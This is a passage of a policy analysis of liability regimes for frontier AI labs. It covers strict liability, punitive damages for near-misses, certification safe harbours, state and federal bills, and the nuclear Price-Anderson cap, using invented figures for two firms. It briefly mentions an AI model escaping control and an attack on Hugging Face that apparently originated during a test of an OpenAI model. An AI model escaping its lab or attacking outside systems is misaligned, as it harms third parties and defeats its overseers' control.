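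In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil wants courts or legislatures to apply strict liability to frontier AI by treating it as "abnormally dangerous", a category for uncommon activities that carry large risks even when people are careful. He compares developing it to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. The comparison fits the training of a frontier model, which only a few companies do, better than everyday use of a chatbot. Strict liability would also spare victims from having to prove that a lab failed to take reasonable care, which they may be unable to do because nobody yet knows what reasonable care means for a frontier model.

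Strict liability can't make a lab pay for a catastrophe that bankrupts it or destroys the courts. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil therefore proposes that a lab pay punitive damages (damages above the victim's loss) after a smaller accident that could have been much worse. This would "pull forward" the cost of the catastrophe.

Suppose that each year a lab's model has a 2% chance of causing a $100 million accident and a 0.01% chance of a related catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm. The catastrophe has an expected cost of $100 million a year, which the lab would never pay. To charge it for that risk through the smaller accident, a court would add

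$100 million / 0.02 = $5 billion

in punitive damages. Shavell accepts a similar multiplication when injurers often escape liability. If a polluter gets caught one time in ten, it should pay ten times the harm when it does. Weil applies the same logic to a harm that the injurer can never pay for. A could pay the $5 billion. A lab with $2 billion couldn't, so his scheme reduces the judgment-proof problem without removing it.

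The scheme also requires a court to estimate the probability of something that has never happened, and a tenfold error in the estimate changes the award tenfold. This brings back much of the informational burden that strict liability was supposed to remove.

In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of the paper, Weil concedes that labs might learn to prevent small accidents without making a catastrophe much less likely. To reduce this danger, he would increase an award more when preventing the accident would also do more to prevent a catastrophe. Safeguards against bad medical advice do little to stop a model from escaping control, so a court should add little or nothing to an award over bad advice. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would justify a much larger addition.

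### Causation, misuse and delay

A victim has to show that the lab's conduct caused the injury, and courts traditionally require a probability above 50%. If a criminal used one of ten equally popular models to plan an attack and nobody can tell which, each lab is only 10% likely to have supplied it, so none pays. Shavell discusses an alternative in which each lab pays according to the probability that it was responsible, here a tenth of the damage.

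The 50% rule can also work against the market leader. If one lab supplied 60% of the models in use and courts judged by market share alone, it would pay for every untraceable attack and its small rivals would pay for none. Making each lab pay in proportion to its market share would still be unfair to a lab whose models are safer than its rivals' models.

Courts may also excuse a firm when an accident happened in a freakish way. This matters for AI because labs don't foresee everything their agents do. Shavell objects that such leniency gives firms less reason to find out what might go wrong.

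Misuse raises the question of how to divide responsibility between the lab and the user. Legal experts at an October 2026 panel said liability is harder to establish when a user deliberately directs an agent to do wrong, or when several parties have modified an open model (Keith 2026, *Panel*). There is precedent for making the supplier pay. According to Kierans and colleagues, nuclear operators remain liable for harm done by third parties if the operators' own security was inadequate.

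Shared responsibility can also weaken strict liability. If a lab and its customer each expect to pay half of the damage, each has only half the incentive it should have to prevent it. Shavell finds that negligence works better here, because a party that takes too little care while everyone else is careful must pay for all the damage.

Labs can try to shift liability to their customers by contract. Dickinson Wright describes one large provider whose updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such terms don't stop an injured third party from suing the provider, but they may let the provider recover some of the damages from the customer. A lab with eager customers can insist on these terms more easily than one still looking for customers.

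Finally, lawsuits are slow. If a lab's investors expect a 30% yearly return, $100 million in damages payable in five years matters to them about as much as $27 million today. By the time a court rules on an accident, the model involved will probably be several generations old, and a small lab may no longer exist.

### What liability costs A and B

Firm B has 1.5% of Firm A's revenue. If accident risk is proportional to use, and use to revenue, then when A has a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 billion accident, B's chance is 0.015%. Under strict liability, A's expected payment is $100 million a year, or 0.25% of its revenue. B can pay at most its $2 billion in assets, so its expected payment is $300,000 a year, or 0.05% of its revenue.

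Licensing, audits and disclosure all took a larger share of B's revenue than of A's. When the risk grows with use, liability takes a smaller share of B's revenue than of A's, because B can pay only a fifth of any bill. If B could pay in full, its expected payment would be $1.5 million, or 0.25% of revenue, the same share as A's.

| Invented rule | Firm A's burden | Firm B's burden |
|---|---|---|
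| Strict liability, each pays what it can | 0.25% | 0.05% |
| Full insurance at a fair price | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| Full insurance, with a minimum premium of $15 million | 0.25% | 2.5% |
| Nobody may train a frontier model without $10 billion in assets | 0% | B has to stop |

A law that made labs buy full insurance would ensure that victims received compensation. But an insurer would have to study B's models before covering a $10 billion accident, and it might refuse to sell any policy for less than $15 million. B would then pay ten times its expected harm, or 2.5% of its revenue, while A's burden would stay the same. The insurance requirement would therefore make the liability rule protect A, the larger firm, when it had previously favoured B.

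B wouldn't buy such a policy voluntarily, because most of the premium would cover losses it could never be made to pay. Even compulsory insurance makes labs safer only if insurers can see how careful each lab is and set its premium accordingly. If they can't, Shavell warns, insurance can make a lab more careless, because the insurer pays however careless the lab is. Weil would require more insurance as a model's dangerous capabilities increase, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026). That would spare small companies with weak models but not B, whose models are near the frontier.

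Shavell describes a tax that could charge B for its risk without an insurer. A firm with $100,000 in assets can't pay for $1 million of harm, but if the harm has a 1% chance of happening, the firm can pay a $10,000 tax. B could likewise pay the government $1.5 million a year. But officials would have to estimate the risk, and regulators usually lack the knowledge to do so.

B would lose its advantage under ordinary strict liability if each firm had to spend more than about $1.2 million a year in fixed legal costs. The advantage also depends on the risk growing with use, which it doesn't always do. The attack on Hugging Face came from inside a test and had nothing to do with how many customers OpenAI had. If B's chance of an accident were 1%, like A's, a fair premium for full insurance would take 16.7% of its revenue.

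For A, an expected cost of 0.25% is small beside the 5.1% that approval before release would cost it in the licensing example. The threat of losing $10 billion in one year may worry A's executives more than the average cost would, but only if they believe it could happen. A lab that puts the chance of an accident at 0.01% will treat liability as a cost of $1 million a year, even if the true chance is a hundred times higher. Compulsory insurance partly corrects this, because the premium depends on the insurer's estimate instead of the lab's.

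### Evidence on innovation and entry

Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, found that the effect of liability on innovation by American manufacturers depended on the size of the burden. Low to moderate liability costs were associated with more innovation, and very high costs with less, as critics of liability often warn. At the average level in their sample, liability raised the ratio of research and development spending to sales by about 15%, probably in part because firms redesigned their products to make them safer.

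Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, found that innovation in medical implants fell sharply compared with other medical devices after patients with failed jaw implants sued the companies that had supplied the material. Large suppliers became reluctant to sell to implant makers because implants were a small market that carried a large legal risk. Patenting of the materials themselves did not change significantly.

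A frontier lab that sells access to its models resembles those suppliers. If courts held it responsible for whatever its customers built, it might refuse to serve medical start-ups and keep its large, low-risk customers. The start-ups would suffer most, even though nobody had sued them. But labs might not stop selling as readily as the suppliers did, because selling access to models is their main business.

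Neither study measured entry into an industry as expensive to join as frontier AI. The medical device evidence in the licensing section suggests that liability can also improve safety.

### SB 1047 and Anthropic's letters

California's SB 1047 would have combined safety rules with liability. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, developers of the most expensive models would have had to set up safety programmes before training. The version before the legislature in July 2024 would also have let the state sue a developer for large penalties even if no harm had occurred.

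In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) offered to support the bill if legislators stopped the state from prescribing the content of safety plans, dropped a planned new agency and held companies responsible for "causing actual catastrophes". Developers would still have to publish a plan and be honest about it. If a weak plan materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability, even if someone else had misused the model. The quality of the plan would help a court decide whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

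Anthropic's reasons were close to Shavell's point about knowledge. It argued that best practice was still a matter of research, and that a new agency without experience of building frontier models could easily require the wrong things. The company had found many ambiguities in its own policy the first time it applied the policy to a product. On misuse, it wrote that nobody would blame a laptop maker for a terrorist's plans, because the maker can't prevent them, but that a developer can train a model to refuse to help.

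Under the proposal, a lab would bear most of its costs after a catastrophe, when it might be unable to pay. Anthropic's argument is therefore strongest for an accident that a lab could survive and weakest for the mass casualties the bill was about. The proposal did still let the state act beforehand against imminent catastrophic risks. The draft federal bill Anthropic circulated in October 2026 uses a similar test of imminent danger.

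After legislators adopted many of its suggestions, Anthropic (2024) told the governor on 21 August that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it wasn't certain. It praised the bill for clarifying that developers might share responsibility for foreseeable misuse, and for tying their liability to the quality of their safety plans. It was still uneasy that the attorney general could seek a court order before any harm occurred. It also noted that the bill would affect companies like itself while "largely exempting smaller players".

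After the governor's veto, California settled for SB 53's transparency duties and left compensation to existing law. Anthropic had warned in its August letter that if the law required only transparency, without stronger incentives, companies could declare very weak safety practices and face only public disapproval.

### Liability bills in 2025 and 2026

Existing law allows some claims against AI companies. In a case against Character.AI over a teenager's suicide, a court let a product liability claim proceed and accepted that a chatbot app could be a product, according to the UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. The claim concerned the app's design, so it is weak evidence of how courts would treat a hacking agent or a model that helped a terrorist. The EU withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in early 2025.

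| American proposal | Who could have to pay | For what |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act, September 2025 | Developers, and some businesses that use AI | Defective design, missing warnings, broken warranties; includes strict liability |
| Senator Blackburn's draft, March 2026 | Developers, and some businesses that use AI | Harm under negligence, strict liability or a broken warranty |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill, July 2026 | Frontier developers | Harm, under strict liability |
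| AI Agent Accountability Act, October 2026 | Developers and operators of agents | Hacking, after recklessness or a lack of reasonable safeguards |
| CLAIM Act, 2026 | Developers and operators of agents | Hacking |

A bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter control of AI, would let victims bring class actions for up to six years after discovering an injury. It would also cancel any contract that made someone else cover a frontier developer's damages, which would limit a lab's use of "solely responsible" clauses.

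The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, could help large labs. Under the bill, a business that uses an AI system could ask to be dismissed from a lawsuit if the developer is available, solvent and within the court's reach, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*. A hospital that bought its model from a large lab could therefore expect to get out of the case, unless it had done something wrong itself. If it bought from a smaller lab that went bankrupt, it might have to stay in the case. Cautious buyers would therefore have a reason to choose the large lab, much as websites kept using Google after the GDPR.

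Blackburn's draft could also have this effect. It would make a developer and a business that both contributed to a harm jointly and severally liable, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). This normally means that the victim can collect the whole amount from either, so B's customers might have to pay B's share. Under both proposals, B's shortage of assets would reduce its expected damages but make it a riskier supplier.

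Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. It would extend the federal hacking law to people who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, a developer would be liable if it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack, and did not put reasonable safeguards in place. This standard is closer to negligence than to strict liability, so courts would have to decide which safeguards are reasonable for a new kind of agent.

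The bill also includes criminal liability, and Murphy said it would make company heads choose between developing responsibly and facing prison. Shavell suggests criminal penalties for people who have too little money to fear a lawsuit. Prison would threaten B's chief executive as much as A's, even though B has fewer assets.

Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would likewise let people sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking, according to Crowell & Moring. Stan reported that the bill Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating would require companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. No text had been published as of mid-September, so it was unclear whether a victim could sue a lab for breaking that duty or only the government could.

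Hawley supports liability partly because he distrusts the labs' own proposals. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that at a hearing on 30 September he rejected letting the labs write their own regulations or exempting them from competition law, and called for a rule of "if you break it, you pay for it". Liability limits the labs' influence over the rules better than licensing does, because it has no entry requirement for them to help set. They could still influence what counts as a reasonable safeguard, since the courts would probably look first at what the leading labs already do.

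## Liability protection in return for certified compliance

A lab may accept stricter safety rules if the law protects it from lawsuits in return. In most versions of this exchange, an approved organisation checks the lab's safety practices and certifies them if they meet a standard. If a victim later sues, the lab shows the court its certificate.

How much a certificate protects a lab depends on the statute. The statute may treat the certificate only as evidence for the jury to weigh, or it may create a rebuttable presumption, meaning that the court assumes the lab took reasonable care until the victim shows otherwise. The presumption adds limited protection, because a victim who claims negligence already has to prove carelessness. Under a stronger statute, a certified lab is liable only if the victim proves something worse, such as recklessness (ignoring a known and serious risk) or intent.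 Full immunity bars the claim even then.

The table applies these rules to Firms A and B. As in the liability section, A has a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 billion accident. B's chance is 0.015%, and it has only $2 billion in assets to pay damages. The victims' chances of winning are invented.

| What the certificate does | Victims' chance of winning | A's expected yearly payment | B's expected yearly payment |
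|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | $40 million | $120,000 |
| Counts as evidence | 35% | $35 million | $105,000 |
| Creates a presumption of reasonable care | 30% | $30 million | $90,000 |
| Defeats the claim unless the lab was reckless | 4% | $4 million | $12,000 |
| Defeats the claim unless the lab meant to do wrong | 1% | $1 million | $3,000 |

### Ball's private regulators

Dean Ball, who also co-wrote the proposal to regulate labs by their research spending, worked out the exchange in detail. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposed the following steps:

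1. A legislature creates a commission, which licenses private organisations that have technical expertise and are independent of the industry.
2. Each organisation publishes its own safety standards, and labs choose whether to join one.
3. The organisation certifies the labs that meet its standards and audits them every year.
4. Victims cannot bring a tort claim against a certified lab for harm that a user caused by misusing its model.
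5. A lab loses this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the organisation withdraws its certificate.
6. The commission audits the organisations too. If it revokes one's licence, every lab that organisation certified loses its protection.

The protection covers only misuse by others. Outsiders could still sue if a model escaped from a lab's own systems and harmed them, so a certificate would not have protected OpenAI from lawsuits over the Hugging Face attack. Claims under consumer protection and civil rights statutes would also still be allowed.

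Ball offered weaker versions. In one, full protection could stop at, for example, $500 million of property damage, above which the lab would get only a presumption of reasonable care, or nothing. In another, the presumption could replace full protection for every claim, but Ball thought some labs might then decline to join. In the table, A's saving from a presumption is $10 million a year, which is no more than the hypothetical yearly audit costs.

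### How California removed the protection

California's SB 813 began in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep records. In March its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, replaced the text with a scheme much like Ball's. The attorney general would designate private certifiers, and developers who joined would get what McNerney's office called "certain legal protections".

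This version protected labs more than Ball's did. A certificate would have been a defence against any claim for injury or property damage, whether or not a user had misused the model. Only intentional misconduct would have removed that protection, so a grossly negligent lab could have kept it.

*SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee for legislators, called this protection civil immunity. It warned that immunity gives people less reason to be careful and leaves victims to absorb losses they did not cause. It also criticised the controls on certifiers, who would have audited their own independence and whose plans the attorney general could not modify. Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow, sponsored the bill. It thought only a handful of organisations, including itself, were qualified to certify.

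| Version | What certification or an audit would do in court |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Defeat the claim unless the misconduct was intentional |
| May 2025 | Create a presumption that the developer took reasonable care |
| January 2026 | Nothing specified |
| September 2026, as signed | Count as relevant evidence, without deciding the case |

The May version stalled in the Senate's appropriations committee. When the bill came back without the legal protection, the trade association TechNet objected that it "lacks clear incentives", according to the California Senate Rules Committee's floor analysis (2026). The objection was reasonable, since a voluntary scheme needs to offer something. But the California Chamber of Commerce had opposed the bill even when it offered immunity, and so had the state's consumer attorneys, who represent plaintiffs. According to the California Assembly Committee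 on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), several AI safety groups supported the bill by July 2026, while tech trade associations still opposed it.

### Protection in return for publishing documents

Two other American bills offered protection without requiring anyone to certify the lab. The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, covers mistakes by AI tools that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use. A developer would be immune from lawsuits over such mistakes if it published an account of its model's abilities, limits and intended behaviour, and kept it up to date. It would lose this immunity if it acted recklessly or committed fraud. Clients could still sue the professional, so the bill would move much of the cost of a mistake from the developer to its customer.

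Illinois's SB 3444, introduced in February 2026, covered much larger harms. It would have protected developers from liability for "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that acted without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. According to PPC Land (2026), the developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, and must have published a safety protocol and a transparency report before releasing the model. It could redact both documents to protect trade secrets. It could skip a new protocol if it did not reasonably foresee that a model would differ materially in its abilities or risks from one it had already evaluated.

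A developer could also comply by agreeing to the EU's safety requirements for general-purpose models, or by giving a federal agency access to its models for evaluation. OpenAI had proposed almost the same options to California's governor in August 2025, so it could probably have qualified for the shield immediately.

SB 3444's threshold was also odd, because a careless lab could have owed damages for an accident that seriously injured 99 people but nothing for one that seriously injured 100. Ball's version with a damage threshold instead protects the lab from smaller claims and exposes it to the largest ones. SB 3444 might have made little difference after a catastrophe too large for any lab to pay for. But A has more than $10 billion in assets, so it could pay for many of the accidents that the shield would have covered.

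### OpenAI and Anthropic in Illinois

OpenAI testified in favor of SB 3444. Its spokesperson said the company supported such approaches because they focus on "reducing the risk of serious harm from the most advanced AI systems". Caitlin Niedermeyer, of its global affairs team, argued for federal regulation to avoid "a patchwork of inconsistent state requirements that could create friction without meaningfully improving safety". In the remarks PPC Land quotes, neither explained why safety would require a liability shield. A uniform duty to publish safety documents would also have reduced the patchwork.

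Anthropic opposed the bill. Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that Cesar Fernandez, the company's head of state and local government relations, said good transparency legislation should not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". This overstated the protection, since victims of smaller accidents or of a reckless lab could still sue, though recklessness would be hard to prove. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that liability usually doesn't depend on this kind of fault when a company does something highly dangerous, and that the bill set the bar very low.

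Anthropic instead supported SB 3261, which would have required developers to publish a safety and child protection plan and created a system for reporting incidents. It would also have made developers liable if their models caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. That liability would probably cost a company with many teenage users more than one that sells mainly to businesses, so the bill may have been easier for Anthropic to support than for OpenAI.

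SB 3444's sponsor, Senator Bill Cunningham, conceded in April that the final bill was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief. The Secure AI Project, which campaigns for AI regulation, said 90% of the Illinois residents it polled opposed exempting AI companies from liability, but its question described a broader exemption than the one in the bill.

Illinois's frontier AI law came from a third bill, SB 315, which relies on compulsory audits and fines. Legislators announced it in May, and the Senate passed it by 52 votes to 5 (Shaw Local, *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, 2026). Both labs supported it before it passed (Zimmermann, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*, 2026), and the governor signed it in July.

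### Juries or certifiers

Ball's main argument for the exchange is that lawsuits are a bad way to write safety standards. Judges and juries with no expertise would set the first ones, based on the facts of whichever case reached them, and a single bad ruling could set the American industry back by months. Victims also tend to sue whoever has the most money. Ball's example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up built partly on Anthropic's model. If Manus had injured someone, Anthropic would have been by far the easiest target, however little it had contributed to the harm.

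Ball also compares AI to electricity and the telephone. Nobody can sue a phone company because a fraudster made calls on its network. He imagines a spring whose water gives apes human intelligence, and asks whether the seller should be liable for everything humans do afterwards, since nobody would sell the water on those terms.

Ball's comparison with a water seller is weaker for a lab that can train its model to refuse dangerous requests, as Anthropic argued during the debate over SB 1047. Negligence law would also make the water seller pay only for harm it should have taken reasonable care to prevent. Ball answers that almost any use of intelligence is foreseeable, so a court could find carelessness nearly anywhere.

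Legal certainty has some value even to a careful lab. Suppose A takes proper care but courts wrongly find it negligent in one case in ten. With a 1% yearly chance of a $10 billion accident, those errors cost A $10 million a year on average. A certificate that reliably prevented them would remove a cost that does not improve safety.

But labs can refuse to join a voluntary scheme, which limits what the certifier can ask of them. In the table, complete immunity is worth $40 million a year to A. If meeting the certifier's standard costs more than that, A will stay out and face lawsuits, unless its customers also value the certificate. Ball expects that they will, particularly in regulated industries. A strict certifier will therefore attract labs only if customers value its certificate or labs fear being sued, and a law that weakened victims' claims in general would also give labs less reason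 to join.

Gabriel Weil, who favours strict liability, told Munis that SB 3444 asked for very little in exchange for "near total protection" from liability for extreme events. The best evidence for his concern is Rogers's finding that medical devices became safer once companies lost the legal defence that the FDA's lighter review had given them. An AI certificate might do less harm than that defence did, because the devices were mature products that companies knew how to make safer, and because one review before sale is easier to pass than a yearly audit.

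### Who checks the certifiers

Competition between certifiers could improve standards, but labs also have a reason to choose the most lenient one. To counter this, Ball relies on the commission's power to revoke a certifier's licence. If a certifier loses its licence because a model from a lab it approved caused a disaster, all its other clients lose their protection too, so careful labs should avoid lax certifiers.

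Revoking a certifier's licence might be too severe a penalty to use. If only a handful of organisations can certify and one covers half the leading labs, revocation would expose all those labs to liability at once, including some that had done nothing wrong, so a commission might issue a warning instead. Revocation also might not help people already injured. Under SB 813's early texts, protection depended on whether the model had a certificate at the time of the injury, so a victim could lose even if the certifier later lost its designation.

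Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose a stronger check. (Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, and the two first published the idea in 2019.) The government would license private regulators, require companies to buy their services, and set the outcomes that every private regulator must achieve, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions approved by a bank's AI. Private regulators would compete on how cheaply and cleverly they achieved those outcomes, and one that relaxed its checks too far would miss the target and risk losing its licence.

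Judging certifiers by their clients' outcomes works best for harms that happen often enough to count. A certifier whose ten clients each had a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe would see one every ten years on average, so a careless certifier could look as good as a careful one for a long time. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that regulatory markets won't work in all circumstances. For rare catastrophes, the government would have to judge the certifier's methods, which requires much of the expertise it hoped the certifier would supply.

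Their scheme doesn't need a liability shield, because companies have to join. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would also have required large labs to hire a federally licensed verifier twice a year. A federal centre could have suspended or revoked the verifier's licence.

Standards can also go out of date. SB 813's early versions gave each certifier a three-year designation, during which the leading model might change more than 20 times at the recent pace. The attorney general could have removed a certifier whose methods had become obsolete, but only after someone noticed the problem. A jury, by contrast, can consider what careful labs were doing at the time of the accident. It was also unclear who would do the certifying. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reported that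 industry groups opposing SB 813's companion bill described AI auditing as "virtually non-existent".

### Who gains most from the protection

If a certificate costs $10 million a year, the defence in SB 813's March 2025 text would leave A $29 million a year better off. B would spend $10 million to save $117,000 in expected damages. Even if B's accident risk were as high as A's, its expected payments would be only $8 million a year, because it has so few assets to pay damages with. B would stay out of the scheme unless the certificate brought in customers.

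Approval, audits, disclosure and liability all burden A, but the safe harbour benefits it, so the safe harbour's binding effect is negative unless the certifier demands precautions that A wouldn't have taken anyway. The direct advantage over B is small, at about 0.07% of A's revenue, but customers could make it much larger. The March 2025 text did not limit the defence to developers, so a hospital that a patient sued over a certified model might have been able to use the defence itself. A hospital that bought from B would have given up that protection. The May version limited the presumption to developers, which removed this reason to avoid B.

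An exemption for small companies can solve the problem under a compulsory audit, but not under voluntary certification. Jeremy Kudon, who runs a coalition of start-ups, told Shaw Local that SB 315's audits were an "expensive requirement" for companies with few or no lawyers, although the bill covered only developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A start-up can also skip a voluntary certificate, but it then remains exposed to lawsuits that a larger, certified competitor can defeat.

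Ball hoped that several certifiers would reduce this disadvantage, with some specialising in start-ups or open-weight models. The protection could be especially valuable to developers of open-weight models, because a plaintiff can always argue that a closed model would have been safer. Ball thinks these developers would face something close to strict liability without a safe harbour. A certifier with standards written for open models might help them compete with the leading labs if its fees were low.

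SB 3444 would have affected competition differently, because a developer needed only to publish documents. B already has to publish similar ones in California, so it could have had the shield almost as cheaply as A. But the shield covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations or more than $100 million of computing power. A company below both limits would have remained liable for a catastrophe under the ordinary rules, while the largest labs would have been liable only for intent or recklessness. A threshold like this spares small companies when a law imposes duties, but here it would have denied them protection. Start-ups that build products on a large lab's model could also have suffered, because victims who couldn't recover damages from the lab would have had more reason to sue them.

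## Liability caps and government indemnity: the nuclear precedent

A liability cap limits what any firm in an industry must pay after an accident, whereas a safe harbour protects only firms that have met certain conditions. Under an indemnity, the government pays in a firm's place. The United States has used caps and indemnities for nuclear power since Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, and several proposals for AI borrow from the Act.

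### Who pays after a reactor accident

Suppose an accident at an American nuclear plant does $10 billion of damage to its neighbours. The plant's insurers pay the first $500 million. The owner must buy this much coverage, which is the most that private insurers currently offer for one site. The owners of all 95 large reactors in the country then split the other $9.5 billion equally, at $100 million per reactor, regardless of whose reactor failed.

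Reactor owners pay these shared contributions, called retrospective premiums, only after an accident. The premiums can reach about $165.9 million per reactor, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). An owner pays at most $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so paying the full amount would take more than six years.

| Damage to the public | Who pays |
|---|---|
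| First $500 million | The plant's private insurers |
| Next $15.8 billion | The owners of all 95 large reactors, in equal shares per reactor |
| Anything above $16.3 billion | Whoever Congress decides |

Under the Price-Anderson Act, the nuclear industry's liability ends at about $16.3 billion. Congress would have to approve any further compensation, and the Act names no source for the money. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the American limit for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion.

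The plant owner has to accept all liability to the public, and after a severe release of radiation it gives up most of its legal defences. Victims still sue under ordinary state law, and they can sue other companies. If a court blames the maker of a faulty valve, the plant's cover pays the valve maker's damages, because the Price-Anderson Act indemnifies anyone who is liable. The owner therefore bears the cost even when another company is legally to blame. The Department of Energy's *Price-Anderson Act Report to Congress* (2023) explains that international nuclear treaties reach the same result more directly, by making only the operator legally liable.

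The Department of Energy is more generous to the contractors who run its own nuclear sites. It indemnifies them for their entire liability, up to $16.6 billion per accident, so taxpayers would pay all of it. Congress made this indemnity compulsory in 1988 and in the same law created fines for contractors who break safety rules. Their employees and directors can also face criminal penalties. The Energy Contractors Price-Anderson Group (2021) told the department that the possible damages were too great for most contractors to risk without indemnity.

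### A temporary measure that lasted

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to make money available for victims of nuclear accidents and to remove the fear of enormous claims that kept private companies out of nuclear power, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff's *2021 Report to Congress on the Price-Anderson Act* (Doane, 2021).

The economist Anthony Heyes wrote in a 2002 Cato Institute article that lawmakers saw the Act as short-term help for an infant industry and expected it to last ten years. Congress has repeatedly extended it. In 2021 the commission's staff recommended another ten years, so that Congress could reconsider the Act as reactor technology changed, but in 2024 Congress extended it by 40 years, to the end of 2065. Reactors that already have the protection keep it for as long as they operate. An expiry date in an AI liability cap would therefore be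 weak evidence that the cap was temporary.

### What the cap is worth to a reactor owner

The cap is a subsidy if a reactor owner would otherwise have to insure against the full damage from a possible accident. The subsidy equals the extra premium the owner avoids, which can't be observed because no insurer sells full coverage.

Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, inferred the subsidy from what insurers charged for the first $160 million of cover. They combined those premiums with the government's estimate of the chance of a worst-case accident, fitted a curve that gave a probability to losses of every size, and worked out what cover for losses above the liability limit would cost. Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998), in a comment, found that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance contracts and overstated the subsidy by a factor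 of four to ten. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office instead started from official studies of how reactors might fail and how much harm would result.

| Estimate | Industry's liability limit | Subsidy per reactor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell, before 1982 | $560 million | $60 million |
| Dubin and Rothwell, after the 1988 amendments | $7 billion | $22 million |
| The same, with Heyes and Liston-Heyes's correction | $7 billion | About $2 million to $6 million |
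| Congressional Budget Office | $10 billion | $0.6 million |

Some of the difference comes from the liability limit, since a higher limit leaves less of the damage for someone else to pay for. Most of the rest comes from different assumptions about the chance of an accident. The Congressional Budget Office warned against treating its figure as precise, but calculated that even a premium of $6 million a year, ten times its estimate, would add only about 1% to the cost of electricity from a new plant.

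Heyes later called his own estimate unreliable. The method assumes that insurers know the true odds of a meltdown and price their policies accordingly, and he thought that none of them do. He guessed that the subsidy was between 0.5 and 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. A large reactor generates roughly 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so even half a cent would come to about $40 million a year, far above his corrected estimate. Economists had about 40 years of experience with nuclear power when he wrote this, and anyone who now puts a precise value on a cap for AI labs has far less to go on.

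Geoffrey Rothwell has also disputed whether the Act is a subsidy. Quoted in Atomic Insights' *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"*, he argues that the government has paid the industry nothing directly, and that victims would get less from an ordinary company, which buys what insurance it can and then goes bankrupt. Heyes had answered a similar argument by saying that if the government paid for his car insurance, it would be helping him whether or not he crashed. They disagree partly about what to compare the Act with. The cap is plainly a subsidy compared with compulsory full insurance, but Price-Anderson may give victims more money than a bankruptcy would, because it draws on the owners of 95 reactors instead of one.

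### Safety, and owners who watch each other

No American nuclear accident has done enough damage to the public to use up the first layer of insurance. The most expensive, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, led to payments of about $71 million in today's money. This is weak evidence about whether the cap made owners careless, because accidents large enough to reach it would be very rare with or without it. Heyes found almost no hard evidence on the question in 2002. An owner whose liability is capped has less reason to prevent a catastrophe, but it would still lose its plant and its reputation, and federal inspectors limit how far it can neglect safety.

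Reactor owners share the cost of an accident. In the $10 billion example, the owner of the failed reactor pays $100 million, or 1% of the harm, on top of what its insurers pay, which is a weak incentive to be careful. But every other owner also pays $100 million per reactor, so each has a reason to find out who is being careless.

The nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects plants and spreads good practice. The Substack writer aashishreddy attributes its creation partly to the shared payments. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) reports that the institute once took warnings a utility had ignored to the utility's board and the federal regulator, which led to the dismissal of the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer. A mutual insurer, owned by its customers, requires its members to belong to the institute. American Nuclear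 Insurers, a pool of private insurers, also sends engineers to inspect plants. Trout gives other reasons why self-regulation worked, including fragile public trust and the constant threat of government action, so it is unclear how much the shared payments contributed.

### Why the cap does not explain who entered

The Congressional Research Service calls the liability limits crucial to the start of commercial nuclear power, and the industry still regards them as a condition for building new reactors. But the government helped in other ways too. According to Rothwell's *Can Nuclear Power Compete?*, it began paying for the design of power reactors in 1955, two years before the Act, and manufacturers used that design experience to offer large reactors to utilities from 1963. The government also took on the cost of disposing of nuclear waste.

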